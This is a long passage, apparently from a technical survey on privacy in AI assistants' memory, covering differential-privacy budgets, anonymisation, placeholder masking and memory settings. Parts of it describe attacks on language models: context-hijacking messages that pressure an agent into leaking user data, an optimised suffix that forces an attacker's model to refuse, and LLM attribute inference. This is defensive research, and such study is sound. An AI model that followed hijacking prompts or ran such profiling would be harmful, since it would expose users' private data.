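The artificial collection would also need refreshing when the real one changes, as Mori and colleagues note. Each refresh that rereads the old documents is a new release, so twelve monthly refreshes at an epsilon of 10 each would add up to 120 for a note that was there all year.

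Reuse could work better with DP-MemView, because picking a style from a list doesn't require many notes. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing old answers to help with later questions, which adds no privacy loss, and RootGuard reuses noisy measurements in the same way. DP-MemView could likewise keep using a style it had already released instead of switching to the generic one. If it used its whole budget of 2 on one choice between two food styles, it would have a 73% chance of picking the right one. It could then use that style for every menu, and the epsilon would stay at 2 for life.

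The drawback is that a wrong choice would last just as long. About one in four users with diabetes would keep getting ordinary menus, and about one in four users without it would keep getting low-sugar ones. Users could correct the mistake, but doing so would reveal information about them to the application. The interface could also wait to choose until Marta's record holds more evidence, which would make a mistake less likely but leave her with generic menus in the meantime.

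## What does such a budget leave uncovered?

With a cap of 2, DP-MemView limits how much an application's requests can reveal about Marta's diabetes. But the cap covers only certain observers, a fixed list of notes and one route from those notes to the replies. Each restriction leaves a gap, and some gaps are easier to close than others.

### The provider reads the original conversation

Kim and colleagues assume that only the trusted interface can read the stored notes. If the assistant's provider runs that interface, the provider can read both the notes and the conversations they are based on. No choice of epsilon changes this, because the system adds randomness only after the provider has seen both.

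Local differential privacy adds the randomness on the user's own device instead. For any two messages that Marta might have typed, the probability that her phone sends a given output can differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This works well for yes-or-no answers from large groups. At an epsilon of 2, a phone can send the true answer 88% of the time, and a company with 100,000 such answers can correct for the errors and estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. Lin and colleagues describe methods that protect feedback by having the device sometimes flip the user's choice between two replies, but they note that this doesn't hide private facts in the question or the replies.

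Whole messages are much harder to protect because there are so many possibilities. Suppose Marta's phone sorts each question into one of 1,000 topics, then sends either the true topic or one of the others at random. The highest probability of sending the true one is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 999}.$$

With 1,000 possible topics and an epsilon of 2, the phone sends the right topic only 0.7% of the time, so if Marta asks about dinners and blood sugar, she will almost certainly get an answer about something else. The phone sends the right topic 75% of the time at an epsilon of 8 and 96% at 10, but an epsilon of 10 lets the provider's odds about her topic change by a factor of up to 22,000 after a single question. Real messages have far more than 1,000 possible meanings, and the privacy losses from separate messages add up.

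Defenders of DP-MemView could answer that it was designed to protect users from outside applications, and that the interface could run on Marta's phone. The cloud model would then receive only the chosen styles, so the cap would limit what the provider learns from her notes. But the theorem treats her requests as public. When Marta types a question about blood sugar, her words go to the model without being counted in her diabetes ledger. Protected hardware is a separate way to keep the provider from reading those words.

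### A useful reply has to reveal something

Suppose an assistant sends a low-sugar menu with a probability of 0.95 if the notes point to diabetes and 0.05 if they don't. Pure differential privacy then requires

$$0.95 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.05,$$

so $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 19, and epsilon at least $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. This follows from the two probabilities alone, so no cleverer algorithm can avoid it. Allowing a delta of one in a million makes no visible difference.

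The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy, assuming the assistant is equally accurate for people with and without the condition.

| Chance of the right menu | Smallest possible epsilon | A 1% suspicion after one low-sugar menu |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 8.3% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 16.1% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 50% |

A cap of 2 therefore rules out 95% accuracy for even one menu. Weaker personalisation only delays the problem if the assistant chooses each menu independently. With 60% accuracy, the probability that more than half of 100 menus are low-sugar would be 97.3% for a user with diabetes and 1.7% for anyone else. That difference alone requires an epsilon of about 4.1 for the series.

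Strict rules are the extreme case. If an assistant never suggests nut recipes to a user with a nut allergy, pure differential privacy requires that it never suggest them to anyone whose memory differs only in the notes about the allergy. With a delta of one in a million, those other users could get a nut recipe in at most one in a million replies. Occasionally suggesting nuts to someone with an allergy isn't acceptable, so the assistant can either withhold nut recipes from everyone or give up the guarantee.

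Coarser replies can avoid the loss when one reply suits everybody. If the assistant sends low-sugar menus to all users, the menus reveal nothing about diabetes. If it sends them only to most users, an ordinary menu can still reveal information. Suppose 95% of users with diabetes and 80% of the others get low-sugar menus. A low-sugar menu then reveals very little, but users without diabetes are four times as likely as users with diabetes to get an ordinary menu, so epsilon must be at least $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

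Personalisation could also happen where the observer can't see it. The meal planner could send ten varied menus to every user, and Marta's phone could pick one without sending the choice back. That would reveal nothing to the planner unless she ordered the ingredients through it.

### Facts that follow from other facts

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can guarantee this, building on an argument Dwork had published in 2006. In their example, someone knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that publishes women's average heights by nationality then lets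 that person work out Gross's height, even if it contains no data about her.

The proof shows how to construct such a clue for any useful database. Suppose an observer can't predict whether a published total will be odd or even. A colleague who knows both the total and Marta's diagnosis says, "Marta has diabetes if the total is even." If the total had been odd, the colleague would have said "odd" instead. Neither the clue nor the total alone reveals anything about her health, but together they reveal the diagnosis. Dwork and Naor extended the argument to databases that publish only approximate answers. They conceded that their observer was "arguably contrived", and concluded more modestly that any promise of privacy has to take outside knowledge into account.

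Differential privacy does so by limiting its guarantee to information directly contained in the data, as *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) explains. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes Dwork's original statement that a harmful disclosure can still happen, but that the presence of the person's own data won't cause it. If an insurer consulted the database before deciding whether to cover Gross, including her data would make little difference to the decision.

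This is a good answer for a medical database, because a study can show that smoking causes cancer whether or not a particular smoker takes part. It is less convincing for an assistant's memory, where the facts that lead to the inference may also come from the user. Suppose the meal planner initially estimates a 1% chance that Marta has diabetes. The assistant then tells it her age and occupation, which the operator hasn't listed as evidence of diabetes, and 10% of people with that age and occupation have the condition. The estimate rises to 10%, but the ledger records no privacy loss. A cap of 2 on the protected notes then allows the estimate to reach 45.1%, compared with 6.9% if the assistant hadn't shared her age and occupation. The cap still holds, because the protected notes have changed the odds by no more than a factor of 7.4.

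The computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala showed in 2011 that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. According to their "no free lunch" theorem, if a system's outputs can reliably distinguish several possible data sets, those outputs also reveal a secret in some imaginable population. For example, if everyone with diabetes took walking holidays and nobody else did, a packing list for a walking holiday would reveal the diagnosis. Calling the list safe therefore requires assuming that diabetes and walking holidays aren't linked in this way.

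### Putting the correlations into the definition

Pufferfish, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala developed, makes such assumptions explicit. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes it, the designer specifies three things: the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer mustn't be able to tell apart, and a set $\Theta$ of plausible ways in which the data could arise. For every pair $s_i, s_j$, every $\theta$ in $\Theta$ under which both are possible, and every output $w$, the system must satisfy

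$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[w \mid s_i, \theta]}{\Pr[w \mid s_j, \theta]} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The probabilities now include chance in the data as well as the randomness that the system adds.

For example, suppose 60% of people with diabetes and 15% of other people have a note about buying sugar-free snacks. If the assistant reveals whether Marta has this note, a "yes" multiplies the odds that she has diabetes by four, for a loss of 1.39. A ledger that doesn't list the note as evidence of diabetes would record zero. If the assistant gives the true answer only 73% of the time, which is an epsilon of 1 for the note, the probability of a "yes" is 54.6% for people with diabetes and 33.8% for others. The loss about diabetes is then 0.48, which is less than the loss about the note because the note is imperfect evidence.

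Ordinary differential privacy can also handle correlated data by treating a whole group of related entries as one. But *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) warns that the noise this requires becomes unmanageable as the group grows. Pufferfish can require less noise because it doesn't assume that all the entries are fully correlated.

The result is only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If the true figures for the snack note were 90% and 2%, the same randomised answer would have a loss of 0.90 instead of 0.48. Nobody knows these frequencies for every note a person might leave with an assistant.

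Adding up losses over time is also harder. Lin and colleagues cite composition results for Pufferfish that hold for certain methods and certain models of the data. Applying them to an assistant whose user reacts to its replies would need a separate argument.

### The operator has to know what counts as evidence

DP-MemView's guarantee for diabetes depends on a complete list of the positions in memory that could reveal it. Kim and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover changes to any relevant position the list leaves out. Yet the MemJoin cases show that a harmless-looking booking code can become sensitive months later, when the user comes across a directory that explains it.

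The operator could then add the code's position to the list, but this may be too late. The interface doesn't have to randomise its use of notes that belong to no protected group, so it may already have given replies that depend deterministically on the code. Those replies have no finite epsilon, and a later ledger entry can't change that. If the operator changes the list because of what Marta's notes contain, the timing of the change can also reveal information, since an application may detect that certain requests start to get generic answers sooner.

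The obvious precaution is to list too much from the start, which Kim and colleagues allow. An operator could put the entire food, health and schedule areas into the diabetes group, but unrelated requests would then also use up the diabetes budget. If every protected group contained the entire memory, each personalised choice would count against every budget. At 0.67 per choice and a cap of 2, the assistant could make only three such choices in total, whether about dinners, trains or birthday presents.

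Lin and colleagues measured a similar loss of accuracy in a small model that learned users' preferences from yes-or-no labels. They kept epsilon at 16 but widened the protection from one label to any 16 labels about the same person. For 24 invented profiles, average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 57.2%, where guessing would score 50%. For 24 real users of a film-rating site, it fell from 55.6% to 50.2%, though it was only 56.3% even without privacy protection.

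### The record keeps growing

Kim and colleagues proved their theorem for a memory with a fixed layout. Their published procedure reads notes but never writes new ones, whereas Marta's assistant adds a note every few weeks.

Basic composition already allows for a growing record, as long as the two versions compared differ only within the protected unit. An operator could therefore reserve empty positions for future notes about food and health, and list them under diabetes from the start. If Marta later confides her diagnosis and the assistant stores it in one of these positions, the original cap still covers it without having to rise.

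This also handles part of the disclosure loop, in which an assistant's remarks lead users to reveal more. A new confession doesn't break the guarantee as long as it goes into a listed position and reaches the application only through the interface. But a diagnosis affects more than the notes about food. Marta might give up night shifts, argue with her manager and start looking for another job. Without diabetes, her work notes would have been different too, and a guarantee limited to the food and health positions doesn't cover that difference.

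The guarantee also doesn't cover what Marta tells the application herself. If a low-sugar menu prompts her to tell the meal planner that she has diabetes, her message isn't post-processing of the menu, because it draws on her knowledge of her diagnosis.

A memory that rewrites itself, such as ChatGPT's broad summary, is also a problem because it may have no fixed positions to assign to a protected group. Lin and colleagues note that a changing layout needs its own analysis. Treating the whole summary as evidence for every attribute would be safe, but it would bring back the limit of three choices.

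### Privacy under continual observation

Differential privacy under continual observation, a separate body of theory dating from 2010, deals with data that arrive over time. A system publishes an updated result after every new entry, and the privacy guarantee covers the entire sequence of results.

Suppose an assistant publishes a running count of the days Marta asked for low-sugar food. Over 1,024 days, it could add fresh noise to each day's total. But the first day's entry affects all 1,024 totals. If the privacy losses are simply added, a budget of 2 allows an epsilon of only about 0.002 for each total. With the usual noise for counts, the typical error in each total would be about 720 days.

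A better method adds noise to the counts for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 days, and reuses the noisy counts. Each day belongs to only 11 blocks, so each block can have an epsilon of 0.18. Any running total is the sum of at most ten blocks. For example, the total after 13 days combines blocks of eight, four and one. The typical error is at most about 25 days.

This method protects a single day, but Marta's diabetes could affect every day in the count. Hiding it would require enough noise to mask a change from 0 to 1,024, which would make the count useless. Lin and colleagues make the same point about averages. One person's whole history has little effect on a large group's average, and the effect shrinks as more people join. A memory with a single user has no such group, so collecting more data doesn't reduce the error.

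The definition of differential privacy matters here too. According to Lin and colleagues, under pure differential privacy, losses from separate batches of data don't have to be added together, even when questions and updates alternate and depend on earlier answers. This rule can fail when delta is above zero.

### Why endless answers are possible elsewhere

Some systems can answer an unlimited number of questions with a fixed epsilon. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) describes one that starts with labelled examples, such as patients' symptoms and diagnoses, and then labels new cases indefinitely.

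The system splits the examples into many small sets and trains a classifier on each. The classifiers vote on every new case, and the system adds noise to the result. Close votes use more of the privacy budget than clear majorities, which use almost none. After a certain number of cases, the system relabels them and uses them as training data for the next round, so each round has fresh data and more of it than the last.

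The fresh data are essential. Naor and colleagues proved that a system relying only on its original examples would need as many as a system that publishes a complete private classifier. For some simple tasks, no number of examples is enough to publish such a classifier.

None of this is easy to apply to an assistant's memory of one person. The guarantee protects a single training example or a single question, whereas evidence of Marta's diabetes may be spread over dozens of notes. It also holds only if the observer never sees the answer to the protected question. That suits a clinic where each patient receives only their own result, but the meal planner sees the replies that the assistant has tailored to Marta.

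The system can also replace its data because many people's cases follow the same rule. If one patient's example is removed, other patients' examples can still show which symptoms indicate flu, but nobody else's questions can show whether Marta has diabetes. Marta's record also has only three notes, while the formula in the general proof requires more than 88 billion initial examples.

Naor and colleagues' system requires all the questions to come from the same source as the training examples, and a few that don't could make its answers inaccurate for everyone. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024) later showed how to keep the system accurate when only a fixed share of the questions come from that source, and gave versions that need less data to learn some simple rules.

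*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) went further and allowed questions that an opponent picks in advance. Whenever the vote is close, Yan's system guesses an answer at random and discards every candidate rule that disagrees with it. Close votes soon run out, so the number of examples needed grows very slowly with the number of questions. For opponents who react to earlier answers, Yan proved this slow growth only for rules that separate cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The privacy guarantee covers the training examples, but Yan leaves the privacy of the questions as an open problem.

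Such systems could still help an assistant learn things that hold for many users, such as which recipes people with diabetes like. The assistant would then need Marta's own notes less often.

### Copies of the same fact

An assistant may store a fact in more than one place. The fact that Marta can't attend evening appointments could appear in a note, in instructions the assistant has rewritten for itself, in a "skill" (a saved procedure for booking appointments) and in the parameters of a model trained on her feedback. A ledger that covers only the notes leaves out the other copies.

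Lin and colleagues' joint bound covers the notes and the rewritten instructions. In their example, the assistant drafts new instructions from private examples, using up to $K$ private steps with an epsilon of $\varepsilon_0$ and a delta of $\delta_0$ each. It then tests the drafts on other private examples and picks one, at a cost of $\varepsilon_v$. Its reads from memory have a cap of $B_a$. Because the same fact can influence all three stages, the losses add up, and the total epsilon and delta are

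$$(K\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_v + B_a,\; K\delta_0).$$

With 20 drafting steps at 0.05 each, a selection at 0.5 and a memory cap of 2, the total epsilon is 3.5. If each drafting step has a delta of one in a million, the total delta is one in 50,000.

The bound holds only if the count includes failed attempts and rejected drafts, and if the fact changes at most one drafting example, one test example and its listed place in memory. The raw examples, drafts and test scores must also stay hidden from the observer, and everything the observer sees must come from the protected results and public information.

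The last condition is easy to break. Suppose an appointment service offers two daytime slots and one evening slot. The assistant reads Marta's original note before booking and never requests the evening slot for her, but it would always request that slot for an otherwise identical user without her restriction. As when an assistant displays its sources, an outcome that is certain for one user is then impossible for the other, so delta must be at least 1. The guarantee then provides no protection, however carefully the assistant protected its instructions and its other memory reads. Lin and colleagues keep the bound by having the assistant choose only between the daytime slots for both users. The user who is free in the evening loses that option because the assistant has to hide Marta's restriction.

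The same rule applies to skills and trained models. A skill that the assistant derives only from protected results and public information adds no privacy loss. If the assistant writes the skill from Marta's original feedback, the existing bound doesn't cover the skill or the bookings made with it. Private training can limit what a finished model reveals, but it doesn't hide the original examples from the company that runs the training.

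Deleting the original note may leave copies in place. Lin and colleagues tested this with AfterDeleteBench, which uses 200 pairs of invented profiles. When the system deleted only the original, the secret could still be reconstructed in 73.5% of cases. No secrets were reconstructed when the system also removed or rebuilt everything its logs traced back to the original.

Finding every copy of an item depends on complete logs. In their own experiment, Lin and colleagues discarded half of the records showing which items came from which. A search then missed 37% of the copies when the discarded records were random and 79% when they were consecutive.

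Even perfect deletion doesn't restore the privacy budget, because the appointment service still has its earlier bookings. The deletion can also reveal information. If the service receives a notice only when a user withdraws a medical restriction, the notice reveals that the user had one.

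## Do anonymising, masking and instructing the assistant help?

Several other safeguards guarantee no limit on lifetime privacy loss, but they let an assistant keep using information about the user. They change the user's message before it leaves the device, a note before the software stores it, the notes the model receives, or the model's reply. Rewriting Marta's messages on her phone limits what her provider learns, whereas instructing the model about its replies leaves the provider with everything she typed.

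### Rewriting text until the guesses fail

Ordinary anonymising software blanks out names, email addresses and other items with a recognisable form, but it misses indirect clues. For example, one Reddit-style comment names no place but mentions seeing the "left shark" live after final exams. The left shark comes from the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

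The researchers behind the Reddit inference attack later turned it into a defence called adversarial anonymisation. As Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, describe it, one model guesses the writer's attributes and explains its guesses, and a second model rewrites the passages that gave them away. If $t_i$ is the text after $i$ rounds, then

$$t_{i+1} = M_{\text{rewrite}}\big(t_i,\, M_{\text{guess}}(t_i)\big).$$

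The loop stops when the first model has no guesses left or after a fixed number of rounds.

The test covered 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure software blanked out the identifying items. Its accuracy fell to 45.3% after GPT-4 rewrote the comments in three rounds, and to 41.6% after five. Using the guesses to guide the rewriting helped, since a rewriter that worked without them was still about ten points worse after five rounds.

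The rewritten text was also much more pleasant to read. In a study with 50 participants, most raters considered 93% of the rewritten samples usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of Azure's. But each round of rewriting removed more of the meaning, and the raters' score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

Broad facts were harder to hide than precise ones. After three rounds of anonymising, GPT-4 still named the right country 46.1% of the time, but the right city only 1.3% of the time. Some correct guesses relied on stereotypes. A comment about shades of lipstick suggests the writer is a woman even if it never mentions their sex, and the only way to prevent that guess is to change what the comment is about.

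Rewriting with GPT-4 cost up to 3.5 cents per comment per round, so three rounds on a thousand messages of similar length would cost up to about $100. It would also send the original text to whoever runs GPT-4. Running a model on the user's own computer avoids sending the text to anyone. The open model Llama 3.1 performed nearly as well as GPT-4, but the version tested is far too large to run on a phone.

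Yan and colleagues tried to make the rewriting more precise with TRACE. This method gives the rewriter a list of the words that most influence a small model just before it guesses, along with a step-by-step explanation of how an attacker might reason. When GPT-4o rewrote the SynthPAI comments this way, its accuracy as an attacker fell from 70.6% to 33.9%. With the earlier method, it fell to 41.9%. On the other synthetic data set, the earlier method did slightly better against GPT-4o. TRACE can also change the text more. With GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, TRACE scored 80.8 out of 100 for readability and preserved meaning, while the earlier method scored 91.7.

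### Making the attacker's model refuse

The other defence that Yan and colleagues propose, called RPS, leaves the user's words alone and adds a short string after them. The string is meant to make a language model refuse when someone asks it to profile the writer. The software starts with a hand-written string, replaces parts of it at random and keeps the changes that raise

$$J(s) = \log \Pr[\text{first word is "I"}] + \beta \log \Pr[\text{next is "cannot" or "apologize"}].$$

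The second probability assumes that the reply has begun with "I", and $\beta$ sets how much the second word counts.

On four small open models, this reduced accuracy from 50–57% to 0–6.5%. An attacker can still guess at random after a refusal, which raises the success rate to 13–18%. One model, Qwen2.5, tended to give its guesses even after refusing. A variant for such models pushes the attacker towards a particular wrong answer, and it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

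Rewriting the text with TRACE before adding the string lowered accuracy further, to below 3% on the four models and to about 5% on Qwen2.5. But the string doesn't alter the text before it, so an attacker who notices it can delete it and try again, and a human reader can ignore it. The search for a string also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, and Yan and colleagues report no results for the added string on GPT or Gemini models. A string made for several Llama models did work on two newer ones that the search hadn't used.

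Adding such a string would not work well for an assistant's memory in any case. If Marta put one in a message, the assistant would probably leave it out when summarising the conversation, so the note would be unprotected.

### Replacing private details with placeholders

Masking can be less destructive if the user's device stores what it removes. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small model that runs on the device and searches each message for private details. It replaces an email address, for example, with a label meaning "email 1" and stores the real address locally. The cloud assistant uses the label in its notes and replies, and the device puts the address back before the user reads the reply.

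Users can choose how much to mask. The system sorts information into four levels, from highest to lowest: passwords and other credentials; sensitive information such as health and finances; names, contact details and other identifying information; and ordinary preferences and habits, which it never masks.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect on three memory systems by asking questions about what users had said earlier. The table shows the share of correct answers when the device masked all three higher levels.

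| Memory system | No masking | Labels that give the type | Labels without a type | Asterisks, never restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 38.7% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 67.9% | 63.9% | 26.8% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 37.9% | 33.9% | 21.6% |

Labels that give the type of detail they replace barely reduce the assistant's usefulness here, but questions about earlier conversations suit them well. If the answer is an email address, the assistant can reply with the label and the user's device will replace it with the address. If the user wants a meal plan, though, the cloud model can't adapt the menu to a condition labelled only "diagnosis 1".

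The evidence on privacy is weaker. Chen and colleagues define leakage as the chance that an attack recovers any private detail, but they measured only how well their model finds and labels the details. The largest version of the model had a recall of 87% on their own invented conversations and 95% on a second data set. These scores give partial credit, so a recall of 95% doesn't mean that exactly 5% of the details were missed. Still, users in the invented conversations revealed about 749 private details each, so missing even 5% would leave about 37 per user in plain text.

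Perfect detection wouldn't solve Marta's problem either. Her taste for cheap, low-sugar dinners counts as a preference, so it would presumably stay in the record as written. A label for a medical appointment would hide the clinic's name but still show that she has medical appointments. This matches the earlier finding that deleting the names of conditions from a memory left inferential leakage at about 25%. Placeholders protect account numbers and addresses well, because nobody can work those out from the label.

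### Giving the model only what the task needs

An assistant can't share information it never receives. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. The first reads the user's data and the task, such as booking a restaurant table, and selects what is appropriate to share. The second talks to the restaurant and sees only that selection.

The first model makes its selection before the outside party has written anything, so the outside party can't influence the selection. If the conversation later requires more data, the agent has to go back to the user.

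The separate selection step protects against an attack that Bagdasarian and colleagues call context hijacking, in which the outside party invents a situation that seems to justify sharing more. In one example, it tells the agent that aliens are invading and asks for the user's data to save Earth. With all the data in its prompt, an agent using Google's Gemini Ultra normally protected 94% of the information it should have withheld, but only 45% after a single such message. With the separate selection step, it protected 97%, and the researchers describe the loss of usefulness as small.

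A selector that withholds records the task doesn't need could help more than an instruction would with the hotel requests that hinted at diabetes. The assistant could complete nearly all of those tasks without the sensitive records, so a perfect selector would have left them out, and they couldn't have influenced the reply. But the traveller wouldn't get the refrigerator, and when a task does need a revealing fact, the selector has to pass it on.

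The 97% also applies to a single question and answer about invented profiles with neatly labelled fields. If an out-of-place field had a 3% chance of slipping through on every task, independently each time, its chance of getting out at least once in 40 tasks would be

$$1 - 0.97^{40} \approx 70\%.$$

Real errors are probably less independent than in this calculation, because a model tends to misjudge the same fields repeatedly. But the calculation still shows why a high score on one exchange isn't enough for an assistant that handles several a day.

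### Warning the user before sending

Dash and colleagues, who examined the donated ChatGPT memories, also built a tool called Attribution Shield. Before the user sends a message, it predicts the note ChatGPT would store, warns the user if the note looks sensitive and suggests a more impersonal wording for the message. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting cannabis.

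The researchers trained open models on examples from only five users, or put such examples in the prompt, and rated about 80% of the predicted notes as highly similar to the real ones. Each prediction took less than half a second, but the models ran on the institute's servers, not on a phone.

The researchers tested the new wordings on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94% to 100% of the new wordings, depending on the version of the tool, tied the content less closely to the user than the originals did. The researchers themselves rated ChatGPT's answers as still equally useful for about nine in ten.

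But a less personal wording can still reveal a lot. Most people who ask how to quit cannabis are probably asking for themselves, and someone who then asks about withdrawal, sleep and drug tests over the following month almost certainly is. Dash and colleagues compared each new wording with its original, but didn't test what an observer could infer from a series of new wordings. The user also has to accept the tool's suggestion every time.

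### The remedies side by side

These tests use different data, attackers and measures of success, so their scores aren't comparable. Kaneko and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by adding several remedies, one at a time, to their 80-session simulations, in which an assistant's use of its notes leads users to disclose more.

Two of the remedies use adversarial anonymisation. One rewrites every user message before the assistant sees it, and the other rewrites every summary before the software stores it. A third instructs the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of 24 kinds of attribute unless the user brings it up in the current conversation.

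The researchers also ran two filters as reference points. The direct filter made simulated users rewrite any message that stated an attribute, and the strict filter also rejected messages that contained hints. Neither is practical, because both reject whole messages and the strict one has to know the user's true attributes.

The table shows averages for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Leakage is again the weighted share of attributes guessed correctly. Another model rated replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, which is how well a reply fits what the user said in earlier sessions. The last column is the share of replies in which the assistant stated an attribute, assumed it or asked the user to confirm it.

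| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory in conversation | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| Direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44% |
| Strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Anonymised messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Anonymised notes | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |

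The instruction reduced leakage to the level without memory. Memory had raised coherence by 1.3 points, and the instruction preserved 1.0 of that gain, compared with 0.3 for anonymising the notes and 0.1 for anonymising the messages. The instruction didn't lower helpfulness, apparently because most mentions weren't useful. In a separate test, deleting them from individual replies lowered the helpfulness rating by only 0.02.

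Anonymising the messages did reveal less than instructing the assistant, however. The instruction removed the extra five points caused by reading the notes, but an observer with the record could still guess 53% of the attributes. Anonymisation reduced this to 49%. Someone who worries about a stolen record and doesn't care whether the assistant remembers much might reasonably prefer anonymisation.

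The fall from 58% to 49% in the simulation is smaller than the fall from 86.7% to 41.6% on Reddit, partly because the simulation figures include more lucky guesses. The anonymiser also handled one message at a time in the simulation, so it may have left many hints that were too weak to support a guess alone but added up over 80 sessions.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and rated quality, and its ratings agreed moderately well with those of human annotators. When Mistral Small 4 did both jobs instead, the instruction again kept most of the gain in quality. The instruction also worked with two other kinds of memory, one that updates individual facts and one that retrieves only the most relevant summaries. With the memory that updates facts, leakage was two points above the level without memory.

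### Why the instruction may not protect against outsiders

In the simulations, the instruction worked by changing what users said next. If the assistant doesn't mention Marta's living arrangements, she has no reason to confirm or correct them, so the record gains fewer facts. A hint that slips into a reply adds little to the record unless she responds with something new.

A hotel or meal planner receives the assistant's reply directly, so a hint in it can be enough to reveal private information. In the hotel tests, a privacy-aware prompt prevented most direct disclosure but was much less effective at preventing inference from such hints.

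The wording tested by Kaneko and colleagues still permits such hints, because it allows the assistant to use what the user "asked for, tried, or preferred" in earlier conversations. This probably helps to explain why quality stayed so high. Marta's preference for low-sugar dinners could therefore still shape the menus that an outside application receives. The list of attributes includes disability and health insurance, but not diagnoses. Adding diabetes would help only if the model treated a low-sugar breakfast as a sign of it.

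The model didn't always follow the instruction either. At a rate of 12%, nearly 50 of about 400 replies over 80 sessions would still contain a mention. Because all the notes remain in the prompt, they can also leave unnoticed traces in the model's choice of words, as the secret numbers did.

### What a stronger attacker changes

In the main comparison, the same model ran the assistant and guessed the attributes. Kaneko and colleagues then gave some of the records to two stronger models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and let them reason before answering.

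| Record written by | Model guessing | Memory | Memory with instruction | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Itself | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 | 62% | 58% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Itself | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Kimi K3 | 66% | 60% | 59% |

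The stronger models guessed more in every condition. In three of the four tests, the instruction still brought leakage to within one percentage point of the level without memory. In the fourth, Kimi K3 on Qwen's records, the reduction was so small that it may have been due to chance. Even with the instruction, though, Gemini guessed 56% of the attributes from Qwen's records, as many as Qwen had guessed without the instruction.

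The researchers didn't repeat this test on the anonymised records, but experiments by Yan and colleagues suggest what might happen. GPT-4o anonymised the SynthPAI comments with the method from Staab and colleagues. From the rewritten comments, a small Llama 2 model guessed 27.8% of the attributes and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 43.9%. With TRACE, the figures were 24.6% and 34.7%. Testing only on Llama 2 would have badly underestimated the leak.

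This is a limit of any test that uses particular attackers. If $\text{acc}(A)$ is the accuracy of attacker $A$ on the protected text, a test shows only that

$$\max_{A}\, \text{acc}(A) \ge \text{acc}(A_{\text{tested}}).$$

An attack can show only the minimum that a text leaks, so even if it fails, a better attacker might still learn something. A differential privacy bound applies to every possible attacker. Staab and colleagues say their method offers no such guarantee, and name background knowledge as one thing that could defeat it.

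A small test leaves a remedy's failure rate uncertain, even against the attacker used in the test. A remedy that fails on 8% of messages would still have no failures in a random sample of 36 about one time in 20, since $0.92^{36} \approx 0.05$. At five messages a day, an 8% failure rate would mean 146 failures a year.

Some safeguards weaken more than others as models improve. A better model can't recover a random account number from a placeholder, or a note that the assistant never passed on, unless something else reveals it. But it may well find clues in Marta's rewritten message that every model missed when she sent it. Anyone who kept a copy can run the new model on it years later, and she can't change that copy.

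## What can settings, hardware and law limit?

Someone can run a better model on Marta's old messages only if a copy still exists. Settings, protected hardware and law can limit who has a copy and who can read it, but they don't change how much a note reveals to someone who reads it.

### What "off" and "forget" mean

According to Anthropic, Claude lists everything it remembers under separate topics, which users can read, edit or delete. Gemini has a summary that eligible users can edit, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Users of Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can delete a remembered detail in the settings or by typing a request such as Meta's example, "Forget that I'm a vegan".

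ChatGPT can also show sources under a reply, such as an old chat or a connected email. But OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, so it might not show Marta why her packing list includes oat biscuits.

Turning memory off doesn't always delete what the assistant has stored. Claude users can either pause memory, which keeps existing notes but stops Claude from using or adding to them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. Turning memory off in ChatGPT doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory back on.

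ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes it less likely to bring up a fact but doesn't delete the source, so a partner or thief who opens the account can still read the old chat. The option resembles the instruction that worked well against the disclosure loop in simulations.

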